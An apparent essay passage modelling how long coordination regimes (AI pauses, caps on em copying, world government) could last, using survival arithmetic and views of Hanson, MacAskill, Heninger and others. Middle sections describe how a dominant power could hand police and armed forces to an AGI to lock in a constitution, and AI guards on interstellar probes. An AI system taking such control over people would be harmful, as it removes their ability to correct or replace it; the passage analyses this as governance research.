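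With ems, the cap's chance of lasting a calendar year depends on whose years the 1 percent annual risk applies to. An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 1,000 years in one calendar year. If fast ems maintain the cap and the risk applies to each year they experience, the cap has almost no chance of lasting until the next calendar year. If human legislators and inspectors maintain it, the chance is 99 percent. Humans might write the law while ems look for ways around it, so the real figure could be anywhere in between.

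### Fifty years or a thousand

Matthew Barnett and Heninger disagree about how long a pause in AI research could last. Heninger reports for AI Impacts that Barnett accepts that existing institutions might pause the research for 50 years by gradually tightening their rules, but thinks a pause of 1,000 years would take something more dramatic, such as a worldwide police state. Heninger agrees that the two cases differ. Most of his precedents are pauses of about 50 years, which he considers useful evidence about a pause of a century but much weaker evidence about one of a millennium.

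A simple calculation shows why. Suppose six restraints have each lasted 50 years without failing, for 300 years in all. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a record this clean would occur only about 5 percent of the time, so the true risk is probably lower. But the record would be unsurprising at a yearly risk of either 0.1 or 0.01 percent, and a restraint's chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37 percent at the first rate and 90 percent at the second. Such a record would also overstate how reliable restraints are, since a historian looking for successful restraints will tend to pick the ones that lasted.

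Barnett's case is stronger if the risk grows. Heninger mentions a common worry that better algorithms will eventually let someone build AGI on a personal computer. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every 20 years. The pause then has almost a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 years, and people living through those years would see very little sign of trouble. But it has only a 41 percent chance of lasting 100 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 150.

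Heninger doubts that a police state would do any better over 1,000 years. In his view, an institution lasts that long only if each generation convinces the next that it is worth keeping. A police state's power won't preserve it if even the elite stop believing in it, so he would bet on an institution with less force and more ability to persuade. If a generation is 25 years, the institution must be handed down 40 times in 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it needs about a 98 percent chance of surviving each generation. A 1 percent yearly risk of collapse would give it only a 78 percent chance.

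But a police state can also choose who takes over. Writing on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that how long totalitarian rule lasts depends mainly on succession. As long as such states have freer rivals, they must expose future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so Caplan calls movement towards one the great political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the great technological danger. Heninger's argument works well against a police state whose rulers are mortal and need to recruit each other's children, but less well if either condition changes.

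### Moving in both directions

A cap that collapses may later return. The chance that it has never failed is therefore too low as an estimate of the chance that some cap is in force on a given date. Suppose coordination forms with a chance of *a* each year when the world lacks it, and breaks with a chance of *b* each year when the world has it. If P₀ is the probability of coordination at the start, then after t years it is:

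P(coordination) = s + (P₀ − s) × (1 − a − b)^t, where s = a/(a + b)

With a = 0.2 percent and b = 1 percent, s is about 17 percent, so the world spends about 83 percent of the long run in competition. A typical period of coordination lasts 100 years and a typical period of competition lasts 500.

| Years from now | Chance of coordination, starting with it | Chance of coordination, starting without it |
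|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 8% |
| 100 | 42% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 17% |

A forecast 50 years ahead depends mostly on which regime exists now, so the dispute about how to describe the status quo matters a great deal. After 1,000 years, the starting point has almost no effect, and the outcome depends on the ratio of the rates at which coordination forms and breaks. If coordination formed at 1 percent and broke at 0.2 percent, it would prevail 83 percent of the time.

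In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says a world government seems "pretty likely eventually", partly because people are so eager to decide their future collectively. But he thinks one built on existing forms of government probably wouldn't last long. He worries more about one that used futarchy, his proposal to choose policies through betting markets on measurable outcomes, because it might be competent enough to keep rivals from arising.

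The model also assumes that an old regime is no more fragile than a young one. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson notes that large software systems and bodies of law become more tangled and harder to change with age, and that empires rise and fall. He cites evidence that firms die at about the same rate whatever their age, as the model assumes for regimes, but also a survival analysis which found that premodern states became more likely to fail as they aged. He leaves open which pattern global governance would follow. If it aged like the premodern states, coordination would fail sooner than a constant failure rate estimated from its early years would suggest.

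Unlike past states, though, a world government would have no neighbours waiting to exploit its decay. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that the lack of outside threats would help it survive even if it did harm. He also expects it to promise more than it could deliver. The historical death rate of states may therefore overstate or understate a world government's risk of collapse.

### When one regime can become permanent

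The 83 percent figure holds only if the world can always change back. Suppose instead that permanent coordination arrives with a chance of 0.3 percent a year and irreversible competition with a chance of 0.1 percent. Whichever comes first lasts forever, so coordination wins with probability:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75 percent

The world could have spent most of its history in competition and still end up coordinated for good. It would take about 250 years on average for either regime to become permanent, and after a century there would still be a 67 percent chance that neither had.

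This assumes that permanent coordination can arise in any year, whichever regime is in force. It might come straight out of competition, if one country gained a decisive lead and kept it. But if people must first establish ordinary coordination and then make it permanent, the result changes a lot. Let x be the chance that coordination finally wins when the world starts in competition, and y the chance when it starts in coordination. Using the same four rates, and letting each regime become permanent only while it is in force:

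x = (0.2/0.3) × y

y = (0.3 + 1.0 × x) / 1.3

The solution is x = 32 percent and y = 47 percent. At a 1 percent yearly risk of collapse, coordination often ends before anyone makes it permanent. A forecaster who gives all four rates still has to explain how permanence would come about.

If only one regime can become permanent, it eventually will, even if the chance in any given year is small. For example, if coordination has a 0.01 percent chance of becoming permanent each year and competition can never become permanent, the chance of permanent coordination is 63 percent within 10,000 years and a near certainty within 100,000. For forecasts as distant as Hanson's million years, whether each regime can become permanent matters much more than how often ordinary treaties fail.

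### AI that keeps a constitution in force

Assadi's example of a million-year world government shows how much permanence requires. If Earth can support life for another 500 million years, such a government would last for 0.2 percent of that time. A government with a constant yearly risk of ending would need that risk to be about 1 in 700 million to have an even chance of lasting the full 500 million years. No record of human institutions could justify an estimate that low, so an argument for permanence has to explain why the risk would fall.

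William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a leader who will probably stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the regime can last indefinitely depends on how fast its risk of collapse falls. If each period is twice as long as the last but still carries a 10 percent risk, the regime has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it will eventually fail. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never failing.

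A dominant power could use AGI to reduce the risk. MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, to describe how such a power could preserve a constitution. It would first build an AGI that understood the constitution and had the goal of enforcing it. It would then give this AGI control of the police and armed forces, or design their robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Because an AGI may change as it learns, the power would also periodically reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

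Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, without a world government. They would need to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides obeyed it. Such a treaty could cap em copying for as long as those AIs worked.

Assadi gives similar reasons why AGI might let a civilisation keep its values. Written instructions lose information, and people die and leave decisions to successors who disagree with them. AGI systems could use error correction to preserve very complicated goals, and anyone who noticed those goals drifting could restore an earlier version. Heninger's problem of persuading the next generation would largely disappear if the enforcers never had to be replaced.

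Ems could serve the same purpose in Hanson's world, which has no AGI to guard a constitution. An em doesn't age, and people can store a copy and run it later. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. An agency enforcing a cap could likewise staff itself with copies of one trusted inspector. The emulation technology that makes competition so intense in *The Age of Em* would also remove one of the main reasons regimes end.

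The argument's first step is its weakest. Holden Karnofsky, who made an earlier case for lock-in on his blog Cold Takes, conceded that it was "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill's version is more detailed, but it still requires someone to give an AGI exactly the intended goal, and rivals to be able to check that nobody has tampered with it. If the goal is slightly wrong, the copies will preserve the mistake. The people who control the institutions must also want them to be permanent, although MacAskill observes that rulers have tried to entrench themselves throughout history and sees no reason why they would stop.

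Competition could also last. A country that used AGI to lock in its own constitution, and then held its share of world power, would be as permanent as a world government, and it might compete with its neighbours forever.

Governments could also lose the chance to coordinate long before anything becomes permanent. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that they may become unable to restrain advanced AI. (He is not Matthew Barnett, who debated duration with Heninger.) He recommends steps that require fairly little now and would keep restraint possible later. In the model, losing this ability would lower the rate at which coordination forms.

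### Colonies that no government can catch

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that competition could become irreversible after people are first able to settle other stars without permission. He calls this period the crucial era for coordination. While the economy near Earth is still growing and producing inventions, a government there can send later, better-equipped expeditions to overrun any colonists who break its rules. The government loses that advantage once growth and invention slow.

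The arithmetic of a chase shows how this happens. Suppose rebels leave at speed v, and pursuers leave T years later at speed V. The pursuers catch up after:

t = vT / (V − v)

If the rebels travel at 50 percent of the speed of light and the pursuers leave 100 years later at 60 percent, the chase takes 500 years and ends 300 light-years from Earth. If the pursuers' better engines only get them to 51 percent, it takes 5,000 years. If both sides have the same engines, the pursuers never catch up. Distant colonists can also evade weapons by moving unpredictably. Hanson writes that "the competition genie would be out of the bottle" when enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough.

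Assadi describes two other ways for competition to have permanent effects, neither of which requires leaving Earth. If technology stops improving, the practices that are most competitive at that point may remain dominant indefinitely, because no new invention will displace them. Competition may also change what people want. A world government formed later could end the competition, but it would be choosing for people whose wants competition had already shaped. In the case of ems, a cap adopted after many generations of selection for hard workers might suit those workers well and still not be what anyone wanted at the start.

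Space settlement would make competition permanent only if some settlers managed to leave. A government that controlled every launch could forbid colonisation, and Hanson lists such a ban among his worries about world government. The government would have to enforce the ban for as long as anyone could build a starship.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short list of common rules. The rules would protect property, forbid anything that might destroy the universe or create suffering on an enormous scale, and limit wasteful races for resources. The AI would remain more powerful than the colony it watched, and would stop any new probe that didn't carry a copy of it. Enforcement would then spread as fast as settlement, so distance from Earth would no longer matter.

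This answers Hanson's argument about distance but leaves the risk of a single unguarded launch. It also depends on how the AIs fail. The proposal argues that, among so many star systems, some would with statistical inevitability go wrong if left to themselves, and the same could be true of the guards. With 100 billion systems and a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in each, about 100 guards would fail if the failures were independent. If all the guards ran the same software and only a shared flaw could defeat them, the chance of any failure would be one in a billion, but a failure would affect every system. The proposal recognises this trade-off, and its proposers would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only the agreed rules.

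Which regime is harder to leave could depend on whether a government secures itself with AGI before space settlement begins. MacAskill thinks settlement might become possible soon after AI starts to accelerate research, because launching small probes to every star in the Milky Way would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. A government that had already secured itself by then could control the launches. But if the first probes left during a race between rival powers, any later agreement on Earth would cover only the people who had stayed behind.

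### Defence strong enough to ignore rivals

A very strong defensive advantage, the last of Assadi's three safeguards, would make it matter less which regime was permanent. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them, but MacAskill suggests that star systems might be easy to defend even after all invention has ended. Assadi adds that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. A group that cared about something other than its own expansion could compete hard until then and pursue its real aims once it was safe, if it was willing to wait and still had those aims.

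Hanson's space chapter shows the limits of this. He assumes that even a moderately developed colony can easily defend itself against invaders, yet life at the frontier is still harsh because colonists compete for unclaimed places, which defence doesn't reserve for anyone. MacAskill makes the related point, about fairness, that if owners can hold star systems forever, whoever is strongest or richest when the claiming starts may stay so indefinitely.

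For ems, too, a secure border would protect only some people. It might let a country maintain its cap on ems and its workers' wages, but the cap would also keep the country's em population small. If nine countries each licensed ten thousand ems and a tenth country allowed a billion, more than 99.99 percent of all ems would live under free copying. The typical em would still earn close to the cost of its hardware, even though most governments had kept their limits.
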